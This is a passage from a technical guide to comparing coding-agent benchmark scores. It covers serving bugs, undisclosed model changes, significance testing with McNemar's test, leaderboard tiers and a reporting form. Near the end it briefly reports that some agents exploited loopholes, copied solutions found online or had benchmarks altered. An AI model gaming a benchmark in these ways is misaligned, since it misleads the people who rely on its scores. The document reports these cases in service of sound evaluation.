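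vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces some of these failures to their causes. vLLM is open-source software for running models. In its first test with K2 0905, only 218 tool calls were valid, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's service. The main fault was in the template that turns a conversation into the model's prompt. vLLM dropped a setting that adds the marker for the start of the model's turn, so the model often continued with plain text instead of calling a tool. Another fault inserted stray code into the prompt when an earlier message was empty. After Moonshot corrected the template, about 1,000 calls were valid.

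Most of the remaining errors were calls to tools that the request hadn't offered. Moonshot's service prevents these with a component that vLLM lacked. The service also tidies up the labels of earlier tool calls before the model reads them. A developer's published score for an open-weight model may therefore depend on software that people who download the weights don't get.

Hosts may also quantize a model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory and money. *compar:IA* (2026), on the French government's site for comparing chatbots, warns that some hosts may do this without saying so. Quantization often reduces accuracy only slightly. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (2026), which collected published results for models with 9 to 20 billion parameters, found that many of the reported losses were smaller than the benchmarks' sampling noise. Quantization may do more damage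 to long outputs, though. Moonshot includes a long-output test in its newer checks because this damage can go undetected in short benchmarks.

Limits on length are easier to detect. Epoch AI found that some hosts cut off answers before the limit they advertised, and others returned empty responses. Hosts also offer different context lengths for the same model. A shorter context could lower scores in a scaffold like mini-SWE-agent, which ends the attempt when the context is full. Epoch AI also found that hosts served the new GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the more established Qwen3. Scores from an open-weight model's release week may therefore mostly reflect bugs that hosts will soon fix.

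Such problems can change benchmark scores considerably. Willison reports that when Artificial Analysis tested OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b on different hosts, the model scored 93.3% on most of them, 83.3% on Amazon and 80.0% on Microsoft Azure. Microsoft traced its low score to an old version of vLLM and fixed the problem. The model scored 36.7% on one host, but that host appears to have served a heavily compressed version.

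These tests measured tool calls and answers to questions, so it is harder to estimate how many points a poor host would take off a coding benchmark score. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, Moonshot's April 2026 post about its newer checks, lists SWE-bench as one of them, but the company hasn't released that part. Until such results are available, it is best to use the developer's own service or a host that matches it on tool calls, and to choose the host before running the benchmark, because picking the one with the best score afterward would reward luck.

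Proprietary models have fewer hosts, but the choice of API can still affect scores. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI reported gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer Responses API instead of the older one that most evaluation software supports.

### When the model changes but its name doesn't

A host can change a model, its instructions or the software that runs it without changing its name. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months. Each time, they sent the letter "x" and recorded the model's probabilities for the next token. These vary slightly from request to request, so the researchers looked for lasting shifts in the averages. They found 37 suspected changes that the hosts hadn't disclosed, 34 of them to open-weight models. The rate on Fireworks was about two suspected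 changes per model per year.

That doesn't show that proprietary models change less often. The method works only where a host reveals token probabilities, which was the case for 23% of the models reachable through the gateway OpenRouter. It also detects very small changes, including new hardware, many of which may not affect a resolve rate.

Changes to proprietary products can be harder to detect from outside. The researchers mention three incidents in 2025 in which the version of Grok on the social network X ran with altered instructions. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) proposes a test that doesn't need token probabilities. The test finds prompts on which a tiny change in the model noticeably alters the output, then sends those prompts repeatedly. It is most sensitive at low temperatures, which several recent Claude models don't accept.

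To keep an open-weight model fixed, evaluators need to save its weights, its prompt template and the software that runs it. Moonshot, for example, corrected K2's prompt template after release, so two people who downloaded the same weights months apart could get different results.

For a proprietary model, the best available approach is to use a dated version name, if the developer offers one, and to test both systems over the same days. If testers alternate between the systems task by task, a temporary slowdown affects both. Repeating some of the first tasks at the end can reveal a large change during the test, but a difference of one or two solved tasks could easily be chance.

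## Work out whether the remaining gap is larger than chance

Two equally good systems will rarely get the same score, even on the same tasks with every setting matched. On 500 tasks, a lead of two or three points may be luck, and on a smaller benchmark even a bigger lead can be. If chance could easily explain a gap, it makes little sense to argue about whether the model or the scaffold caused it.

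### Luck in the attempts and luck in the tasks

Wang (2025) separates two kinds of chance in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. An agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so its score can vary between runs. The score also depends on which tasks are in the benchmark, since another 500 bugs from similar projects might have been easier or harder for the agent.

The second kind is present even if the agent always gives the same answers. In Wang's example, model A always answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and model B always answers 52, so repeating the test would not change the result. But if the 100 questions came from a large pool and each model knows half the pool, the number of correct answers would typically be off by about 5 in either direction, so a lead of 2 is very weak evidence that B is better.

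For a single run, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) covers both kinds. With a score s on N tasks, it is

√(s × (1 − s) / N).

The standard error for a score of 80% on 500 tasks is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so it runs from 76.5% to 83.5%. The formula works badly near 0% and 100%, where an interval shouldn't be symmetrical. Dan and colleagues use the Wilson interval, which gives 98.4% to 99.8% for a score of 99.4%.

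More runs narrow the interval, but only up to a point. Let p be the agent's chance of solving a particular task. If D is the variance of p from task to task, and P is the average of p × (1 − p), the standard error after K runs is

√((D + P / K) / N).

Averaging over K runs of each task divides P, the average run-to-run variance within a task, by K. It doesn't change D, the variance in solve probability across tasks. A hypothetical agent always solves 350 of 500 tasks, never solves 50, and has an even chance on each of the other 100. Its expected score is 80%, with D = 0.11 and P = 0.05.

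| Runs | Standard error in points | 95% interval in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.79 | ±3.5 |
| 5 | 1.55 | ±3.0 |
| 10 | 1.52 | ±3.0 |
| Unlimited | 1.48 | ±2.9 |

A common mistake is to treat five runs of 500 tasks as 2,500 separate tasks. That would give an interval of ±1.6 points, about half as wide as it should be.

If the total number of attempts is fixed, P / (K × N) stays the same however they are divided, while D / N falls as tasks are added. One attempt at each of 2,500 tasks is therefore better than five attempts at each of 500, if that many good tasks exist.

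You can leave out D if you care only about the exact tasks in the benchmark. Wang compares that situation to a driving theory test whose questions are all published. People usually want coding agents to solve new problems, so for most purposes the interval should include D. Wang criticises the Terminal-Bench paper for leaving it out and reporting intervals that cover only the variation between runs.

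### How many runs a small gap needs

Bjarnason and colleagues, whose repeated runs of the same agents differed by several points, also worked out how many runs a comparison needs. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and each system runs n times, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ × √(2 / n). A real gap of Δ should be at least 2.8 times that. Of the 2.8, 1.96 is the usual threshold for statistical significance (p < 0.05), and the other 0.84 gives an 80% chance that a real gap of this size will pass it. Solving for n gives

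n = 2 × (2.8 × σ / Δ)².

With a deviation of 1.5 points and a gap of 2 points, n is 2 × 2.1², or 8.8, so each system needs nine runs. Halving the gap quadruples the number. The deviations in this table are the lowest, median and highest that the researchers observed:

| Deviation between runs | Runs to detect 1 point | Runs to detect 2 points | Runs to detect 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 points | 8 | 2 | 1 |
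| 1.5 points | 36 | 9 | 2 |
| 1.8 points | 51 | 13 | 3 |

Nine runs of two systems on 500 tasks is 9,000 attempts, which would cost about $27,000 at $3 each. The small run counts in the table are also a little too low, because the formula assumes you already know the standard deviation, and two runs are too few to measure it. Wang recommends estimating it from how often each task's result changes between attempts, instead of from the spread of a few total scores. For five runs on 100 questions, each with a 50% chance of being answered correctly, the variance of the task-level estimate is about 500 times smaller than that of the estimate from total scores.

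Nine runs can show that A beats B on these 500 tasks, but not that it would on 500 others, because the formula doesn't account for the choice of tasks.

Repeated runs help more when comparing two systems than when scoring one. The same tasks tend to be hard for both systems, so an unusually hard set of tasks lowers both scores, and much of the luck in the choice of tasks cancels out. Wang found that the remaining luck from task choice is usually smaller than the luck in the attempts, which repeated runs reduce. In one example, two versions of a model trained from the same starting point were 1.7 standard errors apart on SWE-bench Verified with one attempt per task. Averaging each version's results over five successive stages of training increased the gap to 3.5 standard errors.

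Those two versions were closely related. An open-weight model and a proprietary one from different developers probably differ more in which tasks they tend to fail, so averaging may help less. Vrdoljak and colleagues ran each model five times on the 100 tasks of ExpertCrowd-SWE, and Claude Opus 5.5's 3.6-point lead over GPT-6 Astra was still not statistically significant.

Giving partial credit, rather than only pass or fail, can also make a small benchmark more informative. In ExpertCrowd-SWE, it separates some of the weaker models. Gemini 3.8 Flash and three others fully solved between 1.0% and 3.8% of their attempts, so pass/fail scores would have put all four within three points. With partial credit, they scored between 32.2% and 40.0%, and Gemini was clearly ahead of the other three. The drawback is that somebody must decide how much each part of a solution is worth.

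### Counting the tasks on which two systems disagree

If A scores 80% and B scores 76% on 500 tasks, and we treat the scores as independent, the difference has a standard error of 2.6 points. The gap would have to be 5.1 points to be significant. This calculation discards information because it ignores that both systems attempted the same tasks.

McNemar's test uses only the discordant tasks, the ones that exactly one of the two systems solved. A task that both solved, or both failed, is no evidence about which is better. If the systems are equally good, each discordant task is like a coin toss, equally likely to go either way. Let b be the number that only A solved, c the number that only B solved, and n their total. If b is the larger, the exact p-value is

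p = 2 × (C(n, b) + C(n, b + 1) + … + C(n, n)) / 2ⁿ,

where C(n, b) counts combinations, as in the formula for pass@k. This is the chance that coin tosses would produce a split at least this uneven in either direction. (If b and c are equal, p is 1.)

The same four-point lead can be convincing or not, depending on how often the systems disagree:

| Solved only by A | Solved only by B | Discordant tasks | Lead on 500 tasks | p |
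|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 60 | 4 points | 0.01 |
| 70 | 50 | 120 | 4 points | 0.08 |

This also happens with real results. In Dan and colleagues' scaffold experiment, Kimi K3 solved 17 tasks only in OpenCode and 6 only in Pi, a difference of 1.7 points with p = 0.03. It solved 20 only in mini-SWE-agent and 10 only in Pi, a difference of 1.6 points with p = 0.10. The two gaps differ by one task, but K3's results differed on 30 tasks in the second pair of scaffolds, compared with 23 in the first.

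For a quick estimate, the lead has to be at least

1.96 × √n tasks.

With 61 discordant tasks, the threshold is 15.3, so the leader needs to be about 16 tasks ahead, or 3 points on a 500-task benchmark. The exact test is slightly stricter. The lead must be an odd number because 61 is odd, and a 38 to 23 split gives p = 0.07 while 39 to 22 gives p = 0.04, so the leader needs to be 17 tasks ahead.

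Approximate and exact tests can disagree near the significance threshold. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) describes two models 0.46 points apart on 10,042 questions, with p = 0.049 by the approximate test and 0.054 by the exact one. These values are so close that announcing a winner based on one but not the other relies too much on the threshold.

Detecting a real gap reliably also takes a larger gap or more tasks than passing the test once. An 80% chance of detection again requires replacing 1.96 with 2.8. If two systems disagree on 12.2% of tasks, as with 61 in 500, a 500-task benchmark can reliably detect real gaps of about 4.3 points, and detecting a 2-point gap would take about 2,400 tasks. Treating the two systems' scores as unrelated would increase the number of tasks needed. For 40 comparisons between language models, Kotawala found that the paired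 calculation needed fewer tasks, typically by a factor of 2.15.

Many published results include only the two percentages, so a reader can't count the tasks that only one system solved. Wang's rule of thumb for this case is that, on many benchmarks, the difference between two systems with similar scores has about the same standard error as one score alone. Near 80% on 500 tasks, a lead would have to be about 3.5 points to be distinguishable from chance.

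McNemar's test needs a single pass or fail per task. If each system had several runs, you can instead average each system's results on each task and take the difference between the two averages. Dividing the mean of those differences by their standard error (their standard deviation divided by √N, where N is the number of tasks) gives a z-score. A z-score above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

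All these calculations assume that the tasks are independent, which is doubtful because nearly half of Verified comes from Django. A model that is good at Django tasks can gain dozens of correct answers from that one strength. Kotawala checked the effect of this assumption on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Among the top ten models, the test was too small to reliably separate 4 of the 9 neighbouring pairs when every question was treated as independent, and 6 of the 9 after allowing for similarities within each subject. A p-value of 0.04 from Verified is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

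### No neighbours separated in Verified's top thirty

*Coding Agents Have Converged* applied the exact test to the public SWE-bench leaderboards, using the maintainers' published task-by-task results. It compared each entry in Verified's top thirty with the next one down. None of the 29 pairs differed significantly, and the lowest p-value was 0.545. Neighbours' scores typically differed by one task, with 61 discordant tasks. Entries up to five places apart didn't differ significantly either.

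The same test separated 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs on the original 2,294-task SWE-bench, so it can detect large enough differences. The extra tasks and the wider range of systems both helped. Scores on the original benchmark ran from 0.2% to 52.6%, and the typical gap between neighbours was 42 tasks, or 1.8 points, compared with 0.2 points on Verified.

Entries further apart in Verified's top thirty can differ significantly. Of the 435 possible pairs, 194 differed at p < 0.05, but about 22 would do so by chance if every system were equally good. Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are more tests, left 41 significant pairs. Readers need this correction if they search a leaderboard for significant gaps, but not if they picked a single comparison in advance.

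Each leaderboard entry in the audit had only one run. The test is still valid, since a single run contains both kinds of luck as long as the attempts succeed or fail independently. But the audit can't separate the two kinds, and it would miss anything that affected a whole run, such as a slow model server that day.

Separating the leading systems by adding more tasks of the same kind would take a very large benchmark. For the leading pairs that weren't exactly tied, the audit estimated that Verified would typically have to be 52 times larger, or about 26,000 tasks, assuming the tiny gaps are real. Tasks on which one system wins more consistently would be far more useful. If two systems disagreed on 54 tasks in every 500 and one won 60% of those, about 900 tasks would be enough.

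### Wider gaps and tiers

Systems can also be compared on only the tasks where the leading ones differ. Verified's top ten all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed the same 51, so they differ on only 164. The audit rescored the top thirty on the 209 tasks that separated at least two of the top twenty. The range of scores grew from 8.8 points to 18.7, but the test still could not separate any neighbouring pair.

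Suppose A solves 400 of 500 tasks and B solves 380, and remove 300 tasks that both solved. A now scores 100 out of 200 (50%) and B scores 80 out of 200 (40%). The lead has grown from 4 points to 10, but it is still 20 tasks. McNemar's test uses only the discordant tasks, which are the same as before, so its result doesn't change. Removing the 300 tasks makes the benchmark cheaper to run, but advertising the wider gaps as greater precision misleads readers.

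The audit suggests publishing tiers instead of ranks. From the top down, each entry joins the current tier unless it is significantly worse than the tier's leader, in which case it starts a new one. This divides the top thirty into tiers of 8, 12 and 10. The number of tiers depends on the method, since applying Holm's correction gives only two, of 19 and 11.

Two entries in the same tier aren't necessarily equally good. In a typical pair of neighbours, 61 tasks are discordant, split 31 to 30. The lead is 0.2 points, with a 95% interval from about −2.9 to +3.3, so the systems may be equal, or either may be almost three points better. To show that they are equal for practical purposes, you would have to decide how large a difference matters, then show that the whole interval lies within that margin in either direction. This interval is far too wide if a two-point difference matters to you.

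An entry near the bottom of one tier may also be indistinguishable from the top entry of the next, because each entry was compared only with its tier's leader. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, propose giving each model a range of ranks, based on comparisons with every other model. For example, if five of the other 29 entries are significantly better than a system and ten are significantly worse, its rank is between 6th and 20th. A range is more informative than a tier because it doesn't force a boundary between entries that the data can't separate.

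### Kimi K3 against GPT-6 Astra

An open-weight model and a proprietary one have close scores on SWE-Bench Pro V2. These are Dan and colleagues' main results on its 642 tasks, with the number each model solved in Hard, a subset of 51 difficult tasks. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Inkling are open-weight.

| Model and reasoning effort | Scaffold | Score | 95% interval | Hard tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
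| Claude Opus 5, xhigh | Claude Code | 99.4% | 98.4–99.8 | 50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, high | Claude Code | 99.1% | 98.0–99.6 | 47 |
| Kimi K3, max | mini-SWE-agent | 97.5% | 96.0–98.5 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | Codex | 96.9% | 95.2–98.0 | 46 |
| GLM-5.3, max | mini-SWE-agent | 95.6% | 93.8–97.0 | 43 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, xhigh | Codex | 95.5% | 93.6–96.8 | 42 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | mini-SWE-agent | 94.9% | 92.9–96.3 | 30 |
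| Claude Sonnet 5, xhigh | Claude Code | 93.2% | 91.4–94.9 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, xhigh | Codex | 92.4% | 90.1–94.2 | 44 |
| Inkling, xhigh | mini-SWE-agent | 89.9% | 87.3–92.0 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, high | mini-SWE-agent | 87.2% | 84.4–89.6 | 27 |

K3 solved 626 tasks and Astra solved 622. A lead of four tasks is too small to show that an open-weight model has overtaken one of OpenAI's best.

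You can show that without knowing which tasks each system solved. The split most favourable to K3 is 4 to 0, where K3 solved every task Astra solved and four more. Four coin tosses all land the same way one time in eight, so p = 0.125. A lead of fewer than six tasks can't be significant in this test, however large the benchmark, because 5 to 0 gives p = 0.06 and 6 to 0 gives p = 0.03.

The Hard results rule out even a 4 to 0 split. Astra solved 46 of those tasks and K3 solved 45, so Astra solved at least one task that K3 failed. To lead by four overall, K3 must have solved at least five that Astra failed. A 5 to 1 split gives p = 0.22. At the other extreme, if the systems had no failures in common, K3 alone would have solved 20 tasks and Astra alone 16, which gives p = 0.62. Anyone can find the true split in the task-by-task grades that Dan and colleagues released, but no possible split would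 make K3's lead significant.

Astra's one-task lead on the Hard tasks is too small to distinguish from chance either. Dan and colleagues also chose those tasks partly because several models had failed them, which can put those models at a disadvantage.

The same method can show that a gap is real. Claude Opus 5 failed only 4 tasks and K3 failed 16. Even if they had no failures in common, Opus 5 would have won the discordant tasks 16 to 4 (p = 0.01). That is enough to conclude that Opus 5 in Claude Code did better than K3 in mini-SWE-agent if the comparison was planned in advance, but not if it was picked from the 55 possible pairs in the table. With a strict correction for 55 tests, the result would hold only if K3 also failed all four of the tasks that Opus 5 failed.

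If K3 had beaten Astra by 30 tasks, chance would no longer be a plausible explanation, but several others would remain:

- **Scaffold.** Astra ran in Codex, its native scaffold. K3 ran in the much simpler mini-SWE-agent. In the separate scaffold experiment, K3 scored 96.0% in Pi, which is below Astra's score.
- **Reasoning effort.** K3 ran at max and Astra at high, and two developers' labels don't correspond.
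- **Hosting.** Both had 50 minutes per task, which favours whichever model had the faster host.
- **Training data.** The fixes were public before either model came out, so either may have memorised some of them.

Both systems were tested on the same tasks, with the same grader and network rules. A statistically significant lead would have been good evidence that one system did better on these tasks, but only weak evidence that its model was better.

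### A clear winner on somebody else's tasks

A gap can pass every statistical test and still be of no use to a programmer. In *Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7*, Luu makes this objection to DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 original tasks that each model attempts four times. GPT-5.5 scored 67% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 54%. GPT-5.5 did better on 57 tasks, worse on 22 and the same on 34. The coin-toss calculation on the 79 tasks that weren't ties gives a p-value of about 0.0001, so luck is very unlikely to explain the gap.

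Luu still calls the score "meaningless to me personally". Only four of the 79 tasks are in Rust, the only language in the benchmark for which Luu often uses coding agents, and only one of those four vaguely resembles Luu's work from the past year. Looking at just the Rust tasks wouldn't help, because p would be 0.125 even if one model had won all four.

You can use a significance test to estimate what to expect on more tasks like those in the benchmark, but not to find out whether your own work is like them. For example, Vrdoljak and colleagues note that four newer models on the DeepSWE leaderboard (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) were within 0.9 points of one another. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, Opus 5.5 scored roughly twice as much as DeepSeek. The scaffolds, scoring rules and selection of tasks differed too, but someone who had seen only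 the DeepSWE scores would have called these models equal.

The mix of tasks within one benchmark can have a similar effect. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, Astra's lead over Gemini 3.8 Flash comes entirely from the 51 Hard tasks, where Astra solved 46 and Gemini solved 30. On the other 591, Gemini solved about three more than Astra. A team that mostly fixes routine bugs might not notice a difference.

Senior SWE-Bench also has a source of chance that SWE-bench's automated tests avoid, because it uses a language model to judge whether a solution is "tasteful". When Luu had the same solutions graded ten more times, the new verdict differed from the official one 23% of the time. On a benchmark like this, the estimate of uncertainty should include variation between repeated gradings as well as between repeated runs.

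A company can deal with Luu's objection by testing both systems on its own past bugs, but small tests detect only large differences. *Coding Agents Have Converged* puts the reliably detectable gap at about 17 points for 100 tasks if the two sets of results are unrelated. Giving both systems the same 100 tasks lowers it to about 12 points if they disagree on 20 of them. A smaller gap would probably go undetected, and the company might do better to choose by price or speed than by a two-task lead.

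## Publish a score that others can compare

According to *Coding Agents Have Converged*, only 61 of the 134 submissions (46%) on the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard have a single usable model label. Submitters don't follow a common format for model names. Some write `claude-sonnet-4` and others `claude-4-sonnet` for the same model, and some give a web address instead of a name.

Martinez and Franch (2026), in *What's in a Benchmark?*, searched code repositories, company blogs and LinkedIn posts for the missing details. Of the 133 entries on the leaderboard in September 2025, they matched 94 to a single model and 21 to a combination of models. They couldn't identify the model for the other 18, one of which had scored 65.8%. So for about 30 entries, a person can find out which model produced the score by searching sources like these, but a program that reads the labels can't.

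Research papers have similar gaps. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, began with two reports that gave the same model SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart. After an afternoon of reading, they still couldn't tell which score to cite. The reports used different scaffolds, and the official scaffold had changed in the meantime. They then gave twelve papers that introduced well-known benchmarks a disclosure score from 0 to 1. The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and the original SWE-bench paper got 0.20. None of the eight gave the cost of running the models.

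These marks are rough because one person assigned them all in a single pass. The SWE-bench paper lost half a mark partly because it didn't name the software that ran its open model, while another paper with the same omission got full marks. But the researchers found no false statements in any of the twelve papers, only omissions, which are much easier to fix.

### What leaderboards require now

SWE-bench requires submitters to disclose little about their systems. The example in its *Submit to Multimodal Leaderboard* has three lines of metadata, giving the system's name, whether it is open source, and a link. Submitters also write a description and send in their patches, which SWE-bench grades itself, so all entries have the same grader. Martinez and Franch note that the Verified and Lite leaderboards don't require details of the system either. SWE-bench also marks entries that use open-weight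 models and entries whose runs its own team performed or checked directly.

Terminal-Bench is much stricter. Developers submit results for version 2.1 through Harbor, the software that runs the benchmark. Harbor's *Submit to a leaderboard* lists the main conditions:

- at least five attempts per task, all on the task versions that the leaderboard uses
- no changes to the time or resource limits
- complete results, with logs of passing attempts where the leaderboard requires them
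- public access to the whole record of the run.

The metadata file that submitters write is almost as short as SWE-bench's, but Harbor automatically records most of the useful information from the run itself. For example, a public record on Harbor Hub covers five attempts by Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code 2.1.123 at the task `adaptive-rejection-sampler`. Three attempts passed and three ended in errors, with a timeout as the listed error, so at least one attempt passed despite an error, which a percentage score would not show. The record also includes the time, tokens and cost.

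Harbor then has an AI model review the logs. Terminal-Bench introduced rules for version 2.0 under which an attempt scores zero if the agent found the solution online. The maintainers also remove an entry if its developer altered the benchmark or gave the agent task-specific information. They adopted these rules after finding several such cases, and reviewers can enforce them only by reading the logs.

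SWE-rebench avoids the problem of incomplete submissions because its operators run every model themselves. They use identical prompts, each developer's recommended sampling settings, and a context limit of 128,000 tokens, and they publish the prompts in full. They cover about thirty models a month, according to a talk at the AI Engineer (2026) conference. However, a developer can't use SWE-rebench to show how well its model performs in its native scaffold.

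None of these rules apply to scores in a developer's own announcement. Terminal-Bench can only recommend that developers cite the exact benchmark version on their model cards and refer readers to the matching leaderboard. Anthropic's footnote for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was detailed but omitted the number of attempts behind the "high compute" score.

### A form for reporting a score

Two scores can be comparable even if some settings differ. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) separates how a model produces its output from how evaluators score it. The scoring should always be the same. Prompts and settings may differ between models if the aim is to see how well each can do at its best, since a prompt that suits one model may limit another's performance. The first row of the form below therefore has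 to match between two systems, while most of the others only need to be filled in.

The minimum report has enough detail for a reader to judge whether two scores are comparable, and the full report adds what another team would need to attempt the same test.

| Field | Minimum report | Full report adds | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks and grader | Benchmark version, number of tasks counted, rule for missing verdicts | Task list, grader version, share of reference patches that pass | Taking a score on 477 tasks for a score on 500 |
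| Model and host | Exact model name, host, dates of the test | For open weights, the precision, serving software and prompt template | Assuming that one name always means one model |
| Scaffold | Name and version | Prompts and configuration | Crediting the model with the scaffold's work |
| Tools and network | Tools, reachable sites, treatment of repository history | Exact container, results of a search for lookups | Taking a copied fix for a solved bug |
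| Temperature and effort | Both values, or "not settable" | Other sampling settings, token and step caps | Assuming that "high" means the same for two models |
| Attempts and selection | Attempts per task, how one patch was chosen | The selector, and the score without it | Taking the best of four attempts for a single attempt |
| Time and hardware | Time limit, CPU, memory, number of timeouts | How strictly limits applied, model speed | Taking a slow host for a weak model |
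| Cost | Total tokens or total price | Input, output and cached tokens, with dated prices | Treating equal scores as equal value |
| Runs and interval | Number of complete runs, 95% interval | Score of every run, including unpublished ones | Taking a lucky run for a better system |
| Overlap checks | Training cutoff, and whether anyone checked | Method, flagged tasks, score without them | Taking memory for skill |
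| Verdicts and logs | Pass, fail or missing for every task | Patches, grader output and agent logs | Trusting a lead that a paired test would reject |

A blank field is ambiguous, so the person filling in the form should write "none", "not applicable" or "not disclosed". The form should also name who ran the test and who paid for it.

Some entries look complete but omit important details. "Greedy decoding" specifies a temperature of zero, but not which software ran the model, how many tokens it could write or how many attempts it had. Moghadasi and Ghaderi also distinguish between a container's tag and its digest. A tag is a name, such as `latest`, that the publisher can move to a different container at any time, while a digest is an identifier calculated from the container's contents, so it changes whenever they do. Several of the eight agent papers gave tags, but none gave digests.

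A scaffold's name is incomplete without a version number. For the common-scaffold runs on its leaderboard, SWE-bench set the temperature to zero with mini-SWE-agent 1.x, wherever the model allowed it. With 2.x, it leaves the temperature unset, and the model acts through tool calls instead of writing commands as text. SWE-bench warns that scores from the two series aren't necessarily comparable, and readers can't tell which series was used if a report cites only "mini-SWE-agent".

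For a full report, Rombaut's comparison of 13 open scaffolds is a good guide to what else to include. It describes each scaffold on 12 dimensions covering how the agent decides what to do next, how it works with code, and how the scaffold manages context and models. The scaffolds had from 0 to 37 tools and used seven different strategies for shortening a long history, details that few readers could guess from a scaffold's name.

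The minimum report should include the rule for scoring missing verdicts because it can change a score by several points. *Coding Agents Have Converged* recommends choosing the rule before testing, then publishing the number of missing verdicts and two scores, one that counts them as failures and one that excludes them.

When a team reports its number of runs, it should include the unpublished ones. Martinez and Franch point out that a team can try several models in its scaffold and submit only the best result. Princeton researchers instead submitted 21 entries for mini-SWE-agent, each with a different model, so readers can see the whole range of scores.

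If a team can publish only one thing besides the score, it should be the per-task results. These take up one short line per task, and readers can use them to drop tasks that later turn out to be broken, score another system on the same subset, or run a significance test by counting the tasks that only one of two systems solved. SWE-bench already publishes them for most entries, but 10 of the 22 submissions to its Multimodal leaderboard recorded only the number of tasks solved, so nobody can run a paired test on them.

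Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka come close to a full report in their study of coding agents on open-weight models. They published their prompts, agent versions and configurations, model and endpoint names, a row of data for every run, and a file that matches each headline claim to the command that reproduces it. They left out 43 GB of logs and container data. They also disclosed that Claude helped build the benchmark and operate the runs while working in Claude Code, one of the agents under test.

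### The form filled in for one result

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) tried to reproduce the SWE-Bench Pro scores that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. CAIS documented its setup better than many evaluators do, but several fields are still empty:

| Field | GPT-5.4 in Codex, run by CAIS |
|---|---|
| Score | 54.7%, or about 400 tasks |
| Tasks and grader | 731 public tasks, in CAIS's corrected copy; rule for missing verdicts not disclosed |
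| Model and host | GPT-5.4; dated version, host and test dates not disclosed |
| Scaffold | Codex CLI, run through Harbor; version and prompts not disclosed |
| Tools and network | Five GitHub addresses blocked, history cut to one commit; use of Codex's own web search not disclosed |
| Temperature and effort | Effort xhigh; temperature not disclosed |
| Attempts and selection | Not disclosed |
| Time and hardware | 100 minutes, 8 CPUs, 16 GB of memory; number of timeouts not disclosed |
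| Cost | Not disclosed |
| Runs and interval | Not disclosed |
| Overlap checks | Not disclosed |
| Verdicts and logs | Some logs of agents exploiting loopholes; per-task verdicts not disclosed |

If CAIS ran each task once, a reader can estimate the missing 95% interval: a score of 54.7% on 731 tasks is uncertain by about 3.6 points either way. But readers outside CAIS can't work out which tasks GPT-5.4 solved, so they can't compare the result with another system's task by task. CAIS could probably complete most of the minimum report from files it already has.

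### Comparable scores from a closed scaffold

A developer may not want to publish its scaffold, or may use one that outsiders can't inspect. Others can still compare its score if the developer also publishes one from a common scaffold, or if an outside evaluator runs the system. CAIS's tests of three GPT-5.4 models illustrate both options, using Terminus-2 as the common scaffold and xhigh effort for all three models.

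| Model | Terminus-2, run by CAIS | Codex, run by CAIS | Reported by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |

CAIS's three reproduced scores in Codex were 0.3 to 3.7 points below OpenAI's. For the largest model, the gap is about 22 tasks, which luck alone could explain between two runs of the same system. But because all three scores were lower, a difference in setup is also plausible. For instance, CAIS had blocked GitHub and removed the repository history, and its time limit or version of Codex may have differed from OpenAI's. The reproduction is good evidence that OpenAI's scores are roughly right for Codex, but not that they are right to the nearest point.

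On the developers' own figures, GPT-5.4 led Claude Opus 4.6 by 4.3 points, as Anthropic had reported 53.4% for Opus 4.6. In the Terminus-2 column, Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% and led by 6.2 points. If each developer published both kinds of score, readers could see straight away that the order depends on the scaffold.

The common-scaffold score should supplement the developer's own score. GPT-5.4-nano scored almost 15 points lower with Terminus-2 than with Codex, and CAIS found a 25-point gap for the older GPT-5. A developer whose model's score drops that much would reasonably object if the table showed only the lower score.

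An outside evaluator can test a scaffold without its source code, as long as they have a copy that runs. Evaluators can test models in Claude Code, for example, although its code isn't public. If a developer uses an unreleased internal scaffold, it could give an evaluator private access, and the evaluator could publish the rest of the form with the prompts marked "withheld". Princeton's leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified marks results that its team has reproduced, so readers can see which scores don't rest on the developer's word alone.

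If a model memorised some of the fixes in training, it will also use them in an outside evaluator's run, and the score will reproduce. Even with an outside run, the developer still has to fill in the field for overlap checks.

### What the existing proposals cover

Researchers have published several lists of what a report should contain. Each covers part of the form:

| Proposal | Covers | Leaves out |
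|---|---|---|
| Moghadasi and Ghaderi | Benchmark and grader version, scaffold, sampling, cost, counts of each kind of failure | Reasoning effort, network access, hardware, intervals, overlap |
| *Coding Agents Have Converged* | Model, scaffold, version, attempts, whether the grader was changed | Sampling, network access, hardware, cost |
| *Agentic World Modeling* | Exact task and environment versions, full logs, kinds of failure, intervals, conditions tested | Model version, sampling, cost |

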